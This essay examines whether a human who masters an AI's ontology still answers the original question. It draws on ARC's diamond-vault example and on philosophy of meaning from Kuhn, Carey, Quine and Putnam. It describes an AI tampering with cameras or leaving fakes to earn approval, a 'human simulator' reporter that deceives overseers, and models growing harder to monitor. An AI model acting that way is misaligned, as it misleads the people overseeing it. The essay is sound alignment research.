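# Whether a human who masters an AI's ontology still answers the original question

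## Why the answers of a fully informed human became a standard of correctness

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) and used a diamond in a vault as their running example. They published through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend.

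Anyone working on the problem has to say what makes a report correct. One proposal is that the correct answer is whatever the human who asked the question would say after getting all the time and help they need to master the AI's *ontology* (the set of concepts it uses to represent the world). But someone who has learned that much may no longer mean by "diamond" or "harm" what they meant when they asked. The proposal is easiest to understand as the last in a series of attempts, each of which fixed a fault in the one before.

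### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. Most of the AI's plans are too complicated for the vault's owners to follow, so they judge each plan by the video that a camera in the room is predicted to record. The AI searches for plans whose video the owners would approve. Some of those plans protect the diamond, but others produce an equally good video by leaving a convincing fake on the pedestal or tampering with the camera.

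The *predictor* is the model that takes in the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Suppose a thief will rig the camera to show a calm picture during a theft, and the predictor correctly forecasts that picture. Something in its internal state, the latent knowledge, must then track the rigging, or the forecast would have been wrong.

The *reporter* is a second part attached to the predictor. It takes the predictor's internal state and a question in plain language ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") and outputs an answer. People can train it only on *ordinary cases*, those they could already judge with confidence. They hope that a reporter that answers well in these cases will also answer well about plans nobody can follow.

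Training might produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, networks of variables ("nodes") linked by probabilities. The human's net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches these nodes for the diamond and sets the human's node to the matching value.

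Training might equally produce the *human simulator*. This reporter ignores most of the predictor's internal state and uses only the actions and the video to work out what a human who saw them would believe. If the camera shows a diamond, the reporter answers that the diamond is there.

The two reporters give identical answers on ordinary cases, so training does not favor the translator. A single mistake in the human labels would make training favor the simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

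The report dates from 2021, and the problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had some success extracting facts that they had trained models to deny knowing, but facts such as the user's gender need no translation between ontologies.

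The need for translation is growing, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out in English, where an overseer could at least read it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

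### Better-informed labellers

If the labels reflect only what an ordinary observer can see, the obvious fix is to find a labeller who sees more. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human who operates the vault, tries to fool the other humans, and then labels the footage using inside knowledge. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer now gives answers that contradict the labels. But a slightly better bad reporter can still match them by doing the best possible inference with everything humans know. If people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, it checks all hundred. It still fails when the AI finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human has discovered.

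The next scheme is to teach the humans about transistors, using AI assistants to speed up "doing science", which here means every normal way people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. The paper makes the strong assumption that the assistants are honest and competent, and the scheme still fails because of its cost. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and there is no reason to expect human-style understanding to be as cheap to produce. For example, a system that predicts how a protein folds may cost far less to train than one that can explain why it folds that way. Developers on a fixed budget would then end up with a predictor that knows things its human overseers don't understand.

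The third scheme drops the requirement that humans reach the knowledge by their own route. *Imitative generalization* searches directly for the change to the human's model of the world that would let the human predict best, and then has the human adopt it. In symbols, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) \Big]$$

where $z$ is a proposed change, $P_H(z)$ is how plausible the human finds it beforehand, and the sum measures how well a human who had adopted $z$ would predict the recorded observations $y_i$ from the situations $x_i$. A trained model stands in for the human during the search, since nobody could sit through it.

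Suppose, for example, that every husky in a set of labelled photographs stands on snow. An ordinary classifier may learn that white ground means "husky". If $z$ is a written guide to dog breeds, a human will find "huskies look rather like wolves" far more plausible than "huskies are pictures with a white lower half", so the first term of the formula favours the sensible guide. Using that guide, the person labels new photographs roughly as they would if they had studied all the data themselves.

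In the vault example, the hope is that $z$ will add things to the human's model, such as better physics of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The formula doesn't require this. It rewards good predictions of observations, and the plausibility term only penalizes strange changes. In the worst case, which Christiano and colleagues call *ontology mismatch*, the best model may "throw away all of those familiar nodes", and it is then unclear how a human who has adopted it could label anything beyond the observations themselves.

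In a footnote they add a variant in which the model keeps the nodes but changes their meaning. They call this just as bad, or worse if the human doesn't notice. This is presumably because a person with no node for "diamond" can tell that they are stuck, while a person whose "diamond" node now tracks something else will answer fluently, and the answer will go into the training data as a correct label.

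The paper compares the situation to receiving the source code of a simulation in which we all live, along with the means to run it and watch ourselves walking about. Working out the rules from inside might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might see within a few years how its parts match everyday objects. The paper's goal is to describe how people would recognise the right match for any model, not just to claim that they probably would. The description should be a procedure that a team could carry out given enough time, even if no team ever does.

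### From a good labeller to a definition of correctness

ARC states only part of the disputed standard in its own words. Christiano and colleagues limit their aim to questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answer would be "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". They also want humans to be able to tell a right correspondence from a wrong one, given enough time.

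The rest is a reconstruction, which merges these two ideas into a single figure, the *idealized learner*, a human who has had all the time and help needed to master the AI's ontology. It then defines an answer as correct exactly when the idealized learner would give it if asked the same question about the same situation. Christiano and colleagues set a looser test, in which the reporter succeeds if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They admit they have no formal account of "knows".

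The stronger definition is tempting because it fills a gap in the account of direct translation. The direct translator applies functions that map the predictor's nodes to the human's, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by its own admission, cannot specify precisely what those functions should do, or even why they should exist. The human simulator avoids this problem because what a human would say is at least the outcome of a definite process. In the paper's terms, the translator fills in what the human *should* believe and the simulator what the human *would* believe. The idealized learner promises to make the two match, because a rigged camera will not fool a human who understands everything the predictor represents. It also leaves the final judgment to a human.

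Practical work has also used something close to the fully informed human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes a method of the same name that trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that in use the model can draw on what it has learned about an "ideal" evaluator. The method helps only if the ideal evaluator gives the answers people were asking for.

### Concept, extension and referent

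The definition tacitly assumes that the learner and the original human, who hear the same words, also hear the same question. Whether they do depends on which aspect of a word's meaning has to stay fixed, and there are at least three candidates.

A person's *concept* of diamond is the way they think about diamonds, which they use to sort stones and draw conclusions about them. For most people it is something like "hard, clear, expensive stone". The *extension* is everything the concept applies to, including stones still in the ground and odd cases nobody has thought about. The *referent* is whatever the word picks out in the world. In "the diamond is in the vault", the referent is one particular stone, while the word in general refers to a kind of carbon crystal.

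A child and a gemmologist can talk about the same stone on the same pedestal while thinking of it in very different ways, so they share a referent but arguably not a concept. Two people's concepts can also differ in extension without either of them noticing. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces a diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. The diamond never left if being *that* diamond is a matter of continuous history, but the thief has it if what matters is having those very atoms. Two owners could hold these different views all their lives and agree about every stone they ever had to judge.

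Much of the ARC report depends on what a question refers to. Its problem statement requires a question to be about something "out there", labeled Z, whose effects on the sensors the human roughly understands. Direct translation likewise goes from the predictor's net to reality, and then from reality to the human's net. On this view, the learner can come to think about Z in a new way without harm, as long as the learner is still talking about Z. The idealized-learner definition doesn't mention Z and is based on what the learner says in response to certain words, so something else has to ensure that those words still refer to Z.

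One of ARC's own examples suggests that this won't happen automatically. In it, people believe that flu is caused by bad air, or "miasma", while an AI represents viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the hosts ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the AI ought to say yes, because something real produces the pattern that the hosts call miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned the guests one by one, the AI ought to say no. A host who had mastered germ theory would probably answer no both times, because miasma doesn't exist. This host knows more than the others but still fails to give the answer ARC wanted in the first case. Christiano and colleagues regard miasma as a poor test, since the hosts' idea of it is too thin to support unambiguous answers. "Diamond" is certainly a sturdier concept, but it is hard to say how much sturdier once the new ontology is as strange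 as the one they fear.

Recent formal work does not resolve the matter. Friedl and colleagues assume in their proof that the agent and its developers share the same variables. In discussing the limitations, they ask what would count as an honest answer when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

Learning the AI's ontology could be *enrichment* for the person who asked about the diamond, adding knowledge but leaving their concept of a diamond the same. They would then be a better judge of the *original question*, the one they meant before the learning began. Or it could be *replacement*, after which they use the word "diamond" for a different concept. They would then be answering a *successor question*, which has the same wording but a different meaning, and could answer it perfectly without telling the vault's owner anything about the original question.

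## The case that learning replaces the question

The argument that the learner ends up answering a successor question goes like this:

1. Which question a person is asking depends partly on the concepts in it.
2. Which concept a word expresses depends partly on how that concept connects to others.
3. Mastering a very different ontology rearranges those connections.
4. So the learner's old words may come to express new concepts.
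5. The learner answers in the sense that the words have for them after the learning.
6. So the learner's sincere answer may be an answer to a successor question.

The conclusion is only that learning may replace the original question, but even that possibility is a problem for the idealized-learner definition, which counts the learner's answer as correct no matter how the learner's concepts have changed.

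Steps 4 and 6 follow from the others, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject 1, 2, 3 or 5. Many philosophers reject premise 2 for words like "diamond", because they think the word gets its meaning from the stuff in the world and the learner just knows more about that stuff. If a question stays the same as long as it serves the same purpose, premise 1 is wrong. Premise 1 may also assume too much about very strange cases, because the owner's concepts may never have picked out a definite question that could be lost. If people keep their earlier concepts when they learn new ones, premise 5 is wrong, because the learner could choose to answer in the old sense. The view that extending "harm" to new cases is a value judgment challenges none of the premises, but it implies that learning the facts would not settle the answer even if the learner's concept of harm stayed the same.

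### Kinds that cross

Most learning changes our concepts very little. Someone who finds out where diamonds are mined gains a belief about diamonds but keeps the same concept of them. Premise 3 therefore needs a reason to think that some learning cannot simply add to what was there before, and the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn offered one.

*The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) focuses on words that sort things into kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". Two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other. Every spaniel is a dog, but no dog is a cat. If people came across an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of the classification rather than just add a word, as naturalists had to when they met the platypus.

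The same thing can happen when one theory succeeds another. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, and Copernican astronomers did the reverse. Both counted Mars and Jupiter, so the two kinds overlap and neither contains the other. Kuhn concluded that nobody can state the content of "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's vocabulary. If a Ptolemaic astronomer asks how many planets there are, the right answer is seven. An astronomer who asks this, then masters the new astronomy and answers six, has correctly counted a different collection.

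A critic could reply that "planet" referred to the same kind all along and that the Ptolemaic astronomers were wrong about which bodies belonged to it. Kuhn rejected this sort of reply in general, and denied even that "water" had always referred to H₂O.

Kuhn's account narrows premise 3, which makes it more believable. An ontology can be strange without containing any categories that cut across ours. The point-by-point predictor that Christiano and colleagues describe is much finer-grained than the owner's picture, but its points can be grouped into the owner's categories, so the owner would not have to change them. Whether a real AI's categories would cut across "diamond" or "harm" is an empirical question that can't be settled with Kuhn's examples from astronomy. Kuhn also thought that a person could learn a second classification and keep the first, as a bilingual speaker does, which is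 relevant to premise 5.

### Children and the Florentine Experimenters

The psychologist Susan Carey looked for changes of this kind in ordinary people and found them in young children. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a mother who asked her four-year-old whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and added that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he said after a long pause that worms have short worms. To him, a baby was a small, helpless creature that needs a bigger one to look after it, and a small worm is no more helpless than a large one. Mother and son had agreed about every case until worms came up, and she had taken their agreement as evidence that they meant the same thing by "baby".

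"Alive" shows the difference more clearly. Preschool children asked to name things that are not alive mention George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables and chairs. At three years and eight months, Carey's daughter found it funny that statues aren't alive and yet you can see them, since her grandfather was dead and she couldn't see him. Carey concludes that these children have one concept where adults have several, so "not alive" covers dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent things. A child asked whether the sun is alive is therefore deciding whether it is active, real and present, and is not answering "the question we think we are putting".

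*Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) makes a stronger claim. When a preschooler insists that cars are alive, Carey counts this as a true belief that uses a different concept of being alive, not a mistake about cars. If that is right, child development provides a real example of what the argument predicts. A four-year-old wonders whether the sun is alive, and in the four-year-old's sense it is. Some years later, the child has learned a simple biology in which animals and plants are both living things, and now answers no. The child knows far more than before, but the new answer is wrong for the question the four-year-old asked.

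Carey's best-documented case involves adults who did not distinguish heat from temperature. Two equal cups of hot water hold twice as much heat as one, but mixing a cup at 80 degrees Fahrenheit with a cup at 100 gives water at 90 degrees, not 180. Carey and Marianne Wiser studied the writings of a seventeenth-century academy in Florence whose members called themselves the Experimenters and were the first group to investigate heat systematically. They found a single concept, "degree of heat", that had features of both quantities. A bath of lukewarm water contains more heat than a cup of boiling water, but the cup has the higher temperature. A Florentine who asked which had the greater degree of heat, and then learned modern physics, would have no single question left to answer. Carey reports that no theory since the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black separated the two quantities has a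 role for a concept that covers both.

The Experimenters' use of one word for both heat and temperature doesn't prove that they had one concept. They might have lacked one of the two concepts, or they might have had both and wrongly believed that heat and temperature always rise together, in which case one word would have been enough. Carey and Wiser ruled out both possibilities by looking at how the Experimenters used the concept. The Experimenters never measured the two quantities separately or studied how they were related, and they used one variable to explain mechanical effects that we would attribute sometimes to heat and sometimes to temperature.

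Carey also describes distinctions that leave a concept intact. A two-year-old who cannot tell collies from poodles will learn to, and the concept "dog" can keep the same role afterwards. One test is therefore whether the old, undivided concept still has a role in the new system. If it does, splitting the concept is enrichment; otherwise, it is replacement.

Physicists changed their theories of heat several times, and not every change had this effect. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its identity and meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, although each revealed something fundamental about temperature and allowed new definitions of it. Norsen and Carey could both be right, since a concept might break up once and afterwards only grow richer. But if Norsen is right, a radical change in the surrounding theory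 does not by itself show that a concept has changed, so premise 3 needs more support than the strangeness of the AI's ontology.

### Changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, the replacement of a vague concept with a more precise and fruitful one. His example was replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature", which thermometers measure. In 1963, the English philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that giving exact scientific rules for a concept changes the subject and leaves a philosophical problem about the ordinary concept unsolved. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

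Carnap compared ordinary language to a pocketknife and answered that nobody criticizes a bacteriologist for using a microtome (an instrument for cutting very thin slices) instead. The philosopher Patrick Maher later pointed out that the bacteriologist's problem isn't about the pocketknife, whereas the philosophical problems in dispute are about the concepts of ordinary language.

In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) argues that philosophers usually misread Strawson's charge that explication changes the subject. They take it to mean that explication is irrelevant to philosophy, but on Pinder's reading it is much narrower. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be mistaken, and nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate seems to be neither. If we stop talking about warmth and talk only about temperature, the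 puzzle disappears, because one of them is wrong about the temperature. But we still don't know what was wrong with the original reasoning about warmth. The subject has changed because a concept built for a narrower purpose has fully replaced the one that caused the puzzle. If we introduce "temperature" and keep "warm" as well, the charge fails, and we may even learn something about warmth by comparing the two.

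The argument that learning replaces the question also fails when the old concept was not what people wanted to understand. Astronomers redefined "planet" after they found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto. They wanted a sound way to classify objects in the solar system, so they weren't evading a question by changing the definition.

The vault's owner wants to know about a stone, not about the concept of a diamond. Pinder judges questions about things in the world separately, and holds that someone who fully replaces the concept is open to the charge of changing the subject unless there is good evidence that the new concept refers to the same thing. Getting that evidence may well require an independent grasp of the thing. In the vault, the obvious source of that grasp is the owner's old concept, which a learner who has fully replaced it no longer uses. So Strawson's charge supports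 the argument less than people often suppose. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who relies on the learner, but it doesn't show that the learner's new concept refers to something else.

### Where the refining of "tree" might end

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an informal essay, applies a similar worry to AI, using the concept "tree" as its example. People sort things into trees and non-trees using a mental procedure that a good enough fake can fool. An AI that predicts human behaviour will learn this procedure, because it predicts what people will say and do when they see the fake. But people are also trying to pick out what is *actually* a tree, and they approve of some ways of improving their judgment, such as studying a biology textbook. Perhaps "actually a tree" means whatever they would call a tree after improving their judgment in those ways.

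According to the essay, the process might never settle on an answer, might settle on something that is not a tree, or might take far too long. The essay concludes that the concept may not be well defined.

The essay contains no evidence about how likely these possibilities are. One of them, that people will settle on something that isn't a tree, is also hard to state. If "actually a tree" just means whatever the process ends with, the process cannot end with the wrong thing. To say that it has gone wrong, we need an understanding of the original question that doesn't depend on the learner's final answer, and the idealized-learner definition does not provide one.

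The author sees some room for hope, because some concepts may be so useful that any capable system will have something close to them, and "actually a tree" may be one of them. But the author expects an AI's ontology to drift further from ours as the AI becomes more capable.

In the comments, a reader asks whether human ideas would drift just as far if people were left to themselves. The author replies that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others. A simple repair, then, would be to trust the learner as long as the original person would approve of each step.

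### A hundred vault outcomes

An invented example shows why approval is not enough. Suppose the vault's AI could bring about 100 outcomes, and for each one someone asks, "Is the diamond in the vault?" Ninety of the outcomes are ordinary. In 60 of these the diamond has never left its pedestal, and in the other 30 a thief has taken it and left glass or nothing. In the remaining 10, which are strange, a machine has taken the diamond apart and built a new one, atom by atom, with exactly the same crystal structure.

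Two people master the AI's ontology. One comes to think of the diamond as a particular structure and says yes to all 10 strange cases, for a total of 70 yeses. The other comes to think of it as an object with an unbroken history and says no to all 10, for a total of 60 yeses.

| Outcomes | Number | Learner who goes by structure | Learner who goes by history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stone never left | 60 | Yes | Yes |
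| The stone is gone | 30 | No | No |
| A machine rebuilt the stone | 10 | Yes | No |

Both learners agree with every judgment the owner made before the learning, and both endorse how they reached their current view. One is glad to have understood that a diamond is a pattern of carbon atoms, and the other is glad to have understood how a copy differs from the original. Each would say they have finally found out what they meant all along. They cannot both be right about the owner's question, and possibly neither is. So neither agreement on old cases nor the learner's approval of the change shows which question a learner has answered.

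The idealized learner was meant to break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator, but the same kind of tie now arises between two idealized learners. The strange cases can matter even if they are normally rare, because the AI searches for plans that people will approve. If rebuilding a stone is easier than guarding it, a learner who accepts rebuilt stones will soon see many of them.

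It might help to describe the rebuilt stone to the owner before any learning takes place and write down what the owner says. How much this helps depends on whether anyone can distinguish changing a belief from changing a concept.

### Can anyone tell a new concept from a new belief?

Premise 2 is plausible only if some connections belong to the concept while others are just things people believe. If every change in a concept's connections produced a new concept, nobody could ever find out the answer to their own question. An owner who opened the vault and saw the diamond would gain a belief about the diamond, and so would have changed the question.

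The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there was any such division. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), he argued that we test beliefs against experience as a group, not one at a time. We can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of our other beliefs. We can also give up any statement, even a law of logic. Quine asked how revising logic to simplify quantum mechanics differed in principle from the shift from Ptolemy to Kepler. If there is no difference, we can't divide statements about diamonds into those that are part of the word's meaning and those that are only information.

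Quine's doubt undermines both the claim that the learner has replaced the concept of a diamond and the claim that the learner has kept it. Yet the owner needs to know whether the concept has changed in order to decide whether to defer to the learner. The owner should normally defer if they disagree about the facts, since the learner knows more, but has no reason to defer if they only mean different things by "diamond".

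Grice and Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that admitting a statement was false differs from changing the meaning of its words, but they gave no test for telling the two apart. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, tries to supply one, building on an idea of Carnap's. In his example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. Someone shows him a tidy unmarried man of 25, and Fred says that this man is not a bachelor, since bachelors must be over 30. To determine whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor", Chalmers asks what Fred would have said if someone had described the man to him beforehand. If Fred would have given the same verdict, he had an unusual concept all along; otherwise, his concept has changed.

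People make mistakes, so Chalmers adds that the person must be fully rational, and puts the test in terms of probability. Let $S$ be a sentence and $E$ everything the person learns between an earlier and a later time. If the meaning of $S$ stays the same, then

$$cr_2(S) = cr_1(S \mid E)$$

where $cr_2(S)$ is the person's later confidence in $S$, and $cr_1(S \mid E)$ is how confident they were earlier that $S$ would be true if $E$ was. When a fully rational person breaks this rule, the meaning of $S$ must have changed.

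Suppose that before any learning, the owner is 90 percent confident that the diamond would still be in the vault if a machine had taken the stone apart and rebuilt it. Later the owner learns that this has happened, makes no error in reasoning, and is 90 percent confident that the diamond is gone. By Chalmers's test, the meaning of "the diamond" has changed.

This is the argument's best answer to Quine, but it is harder to apply to an idealized learner. The learner finds out much more than that a machine rebuilt a stone, so $E$ has to include everything they learned about the AI's ontology. The owner could not have had a view beforehand about evidence stated in concepts the owner lacked. Chalmers concedes a related gap in the version of the test that relies on verdicts about described cases, which assumes that the words describing the case have kept their meanings. He thinks the version based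 on probability may avoid or reduce this problem. Quine took Carnap's original idea seriously, and replied that many different assignments of reference would fit the same behaviour. Topey considers Chalmers's proposal in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms* and still concludes that a principled criterion for change of meaning is hard to find.

The test therefore works best on cases the owner can understand in advance, like the rebuilt stone, but the idealized learner was meant for cases the owner can't understand. Carey's test is based on the role a concept plays in a whole theory and doesn't depend on advance verdicts, but Carey accepts that many differences between concepts are a matter of degree. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the Florentine concept of heat and the two-year-old's concept of a dog are clear cases on opposite sides of the line,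 even if nobody can say exactly where the line is.

### Davidson on rival schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people could have radically different sets of concepts. He observed that writers who claim two outlooks can't be compared go on to compare them in plain English. Kuhn, for example, is "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and he says it in the language we use after it.

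Davidson's deeper objection is that we can understand people only by assuming that they are right about most things. We can't work out what they mean without some idea of what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. Because we have to make this assumption, we could never have grounds for saying that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike our own. Even when the disagreement is small, he adds, no principle or evidence can force us to say that it lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs.

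Davidson's argument is strong against the idea of a mind so alien that we could translate nothing it says. But the case for replacement only requires a few words to change while most stay the same, and Davidson allows for that. He grants that a word in one language may have an extension that no word in another language matches, and that we can make sense of such failures of translation when they are local, because everything around them translates well. Kuhn's later examples are all local. For instance, English speakers can say "the cat sat on the mat" in many situations where a French speaker would have to choose between *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and no single French sentence covers exactly the same situations.

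Being able to explain an old concept is also different from still having a word for it. Carey, following Kuhn, gives the example of the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who used "dephlogisticated air" sometimes for what we call oxygen and sometimes for air with extra oxygen in it. A historian can substitute the right modern phrase each time, but the result no longer makes sense as a whole, because Priestley thought that everything he called dephlogisticated shared one essential property. To follow him, we have to learn his concept from the historian. Similarly, a learner who could explain the owner's old concept perfectly well might not be using it when asked about the diamond.

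Davidson supports the argument on one point. He imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to stop talking about feelings and talk about the body's physical states instead. The minister couldn't tell whether anyone had obeyed, since people might use the new phrases to express the old ideas. Davidson concludes that keeping the old vocabulary doesn't show whether the concepts are the same or different. The idealized-learner definition has no evidence on this except the retained vocabulary.

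His remaining claim is that evidence can't force us to choose between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. His own example suggests that evidence can still favour one. A friend sees a passing ketch, which differs from a yawl in where the smaller mast stands, and admires the "handsome yawl". If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more reasonable to think that they use "yawl" in an unusual way than that they have misjudged the mast's position. We can judge this because we can see the boat too, but the vault's owner often can't check the outcome for themselves. When the learner says "no, the diamond isn't there" about an outcome too complicated for the owner to follow, the owner can't use such a check to tell whether the learner has spotted a theft or is using the word differently.

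## The view that the learner knows more about the same thing

The philosophers who reject premise 2 for words like "diamond" think the word keeps referring to the kind of thing people first applied it to, however much the learner's thinking about diamonds changes. If they are right, the learner is the best person to answer the original question.

The vault story lends this view some support. If "diamond" applied to whatever the owner would classify as a diamond, a good enough fake would be a diamond, and the AI would have nothing to disclose. Anyone who worries about the fake accepts that whether the word applies to a stone can depend on facts the owner can't detect.

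### Putnam's two planets

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam worked out the best-known argument for this view. Floyd (2010) writes in *Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"* that Putnam was responding in part to the then popular idea that the meanings and referents of our terms change when our beliefs do. That idea is close to premise 2 of the case for replacement.

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) argues that two assumptions he thinks nearly everyone had made can't both be true. The first is that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension.

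Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a substance with a long formula that he shortens to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

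The thought experiment is set in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. An Earth speaker named Oscar has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every thought and feeling. When Oscar says "water" he is talking about H₂O, and when his double says it he is talking about XYZ. Their psychological states are the same but the extension of "water" differs between them, so psychological state can't determine extension.

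Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argues that "water" meant the same thing in 1750 as in 1850, against the objection that the word once covered both H2O and XYZ and chemists later narrowed it. When someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", they mean that anything else counts as water if it is *the same liquid* as this. They also assume that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what people around them call water, and they take the explanation back if it turns out to be gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that can take any amount of research to settle, and Putnam adds that later research could overturn even the most certain verdict. An Oscar who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been mistaken about whether it was the same liquid as the water in Lake Michigan, and his successors in 1850 would have known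 that it wasn't.

If that is right, the learner is to the vault's owner as a chemist of 1850 is to Oscar. The owner also doesn't need to know what makes something a diamond for the word "diamond" to refer to diamonds. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms because he relies on people who can. Most people who wear gold rings also rely on others to say what is really gold. An owner who would accept a gemmologist's verdict on a doubtful stone already defers to someone better informed about what the word applies to, and the learner is better informed than any gemmologist.

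*The Meaning of "Meaning"* responds to the objection that we are forcing our own standards on people who never had them. Its example is a piece of metal, X, that passed every test for gold known to Archimedes but isn't gold. Putnam imagines us experimenting on X while Archimedes watched. X might have separated into two metals when melted, or boiled at a different temperature from gold. Archimedes could have seen that X behaved unlike the rest of his gold without knowing any modern theory, and Putnam thinks he would have concluded that X might not be gold. Like Chalmers's test for a change of meaning, this argument works only for differences that we could have shown to the earlier speaker.

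McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, raises a different difficulty, drawing on the philosopher of physics Erik Curiel. Water's structure is so tightly linked to its boiling point, viscosity and other properties that if a liquid had the same properties but a different structure, quantum mechanics would be wrong. But the success of theories like quantum mechanics is our reason for thinking that structure matters, so a scientist who found Twin Earth might have no idea what to call the liquid there.

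This is a serious problem for Twin Earth but a small one for the vault, because a fake diamond only has to fool the owner, not match a real one in every property. Known physics allows such a fake.

### Kripke on fixing a reference

Saul Kripke reached a similar view by way of names, in lectures from January 1970 published as *Naming and Necessity*. In his account, someone introduces a name by pointing at a thing or describing it, and other people then pick the name up from one another. Kripke's main point is that the description *fixes the reference* (it tells people which thing the name is for) but doesn't become the name's meaning. Suppose someone introduces "Hesperus" as the name of a certain bright body in the evening sky. If a collision had knocked that body off course long ago, it would never have appeared in the evening, but it would still have been Hesperus.

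Kripke calls such a name *rigid*, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. Suppose someone also introduces "Phosphorus" for a body visible before sunrise. Both names refer to the planet Venus. It took observation to discover this, but the discovery didn't change what either name referred to. A person who wondered whether Hesperus had moons, and then learned that it was Phosphorus, would still be wondering about Venus.

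Kripke treats scientific discoveries such as "heat is the motion of molecules" in the same way. People picked out heat by how it felt, and then found out what it was. Similarly, they picked out diamonds by the description "hard, clear, expensive stone." A learner who drops every part of that description can still be talking about the same stuff. So premise 2 fails for words that work like this, because their connections to other concepts can change without changing what they refer to.

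### Diamonds and warmth in writing about AI

Christiano and colleagues rely on much the same picture when they translate between the predictor's model and the owner's by way of what both represent in the world. The predictor's nodes and the owner's look nothing alike, and they match only because both are about where the same diamond is. The ARC report describes questions about tampering as "not philosophically fraught", since they concern objective properties of the outside world. It doesn't explain what makes the owner's node about diamonds and not about things that look like diamonds. Putnam and Kripke's explanation would be that the owner's word got its reference from actual diamonds.

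A goal written into a machine may have no such link. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as type 6 (carbon) objects in its model, each bound to four others of the same type. The AI can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of indivisible atoms. When it meets evidence of nuclear physics, its best explanation is that a giant computer built of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclei and feeding it the results. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and ignores ours.

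A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. The article calls this step *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for it. So even though human words can keep their reference through a change of theory, a variable in a model may not.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, recommends that people rebind their values in this way. It imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, not just the feeling of it. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles gives them no sense of warmth, so they might despair and say that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky advises them instead to accept that valuable things can have parts, and to go on valuing heat now that they know what it consists of.

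This is explicitly a claim about what people *should* go on valuing, and it is weaker than Putnam's. If Putnam is right, the learner's word still refers to heat whatever the learner cares about. Yudkowsky's claim, if true, gives the learner a good reason to keep caring about heat but leaves open whether the word's meaning has changed.

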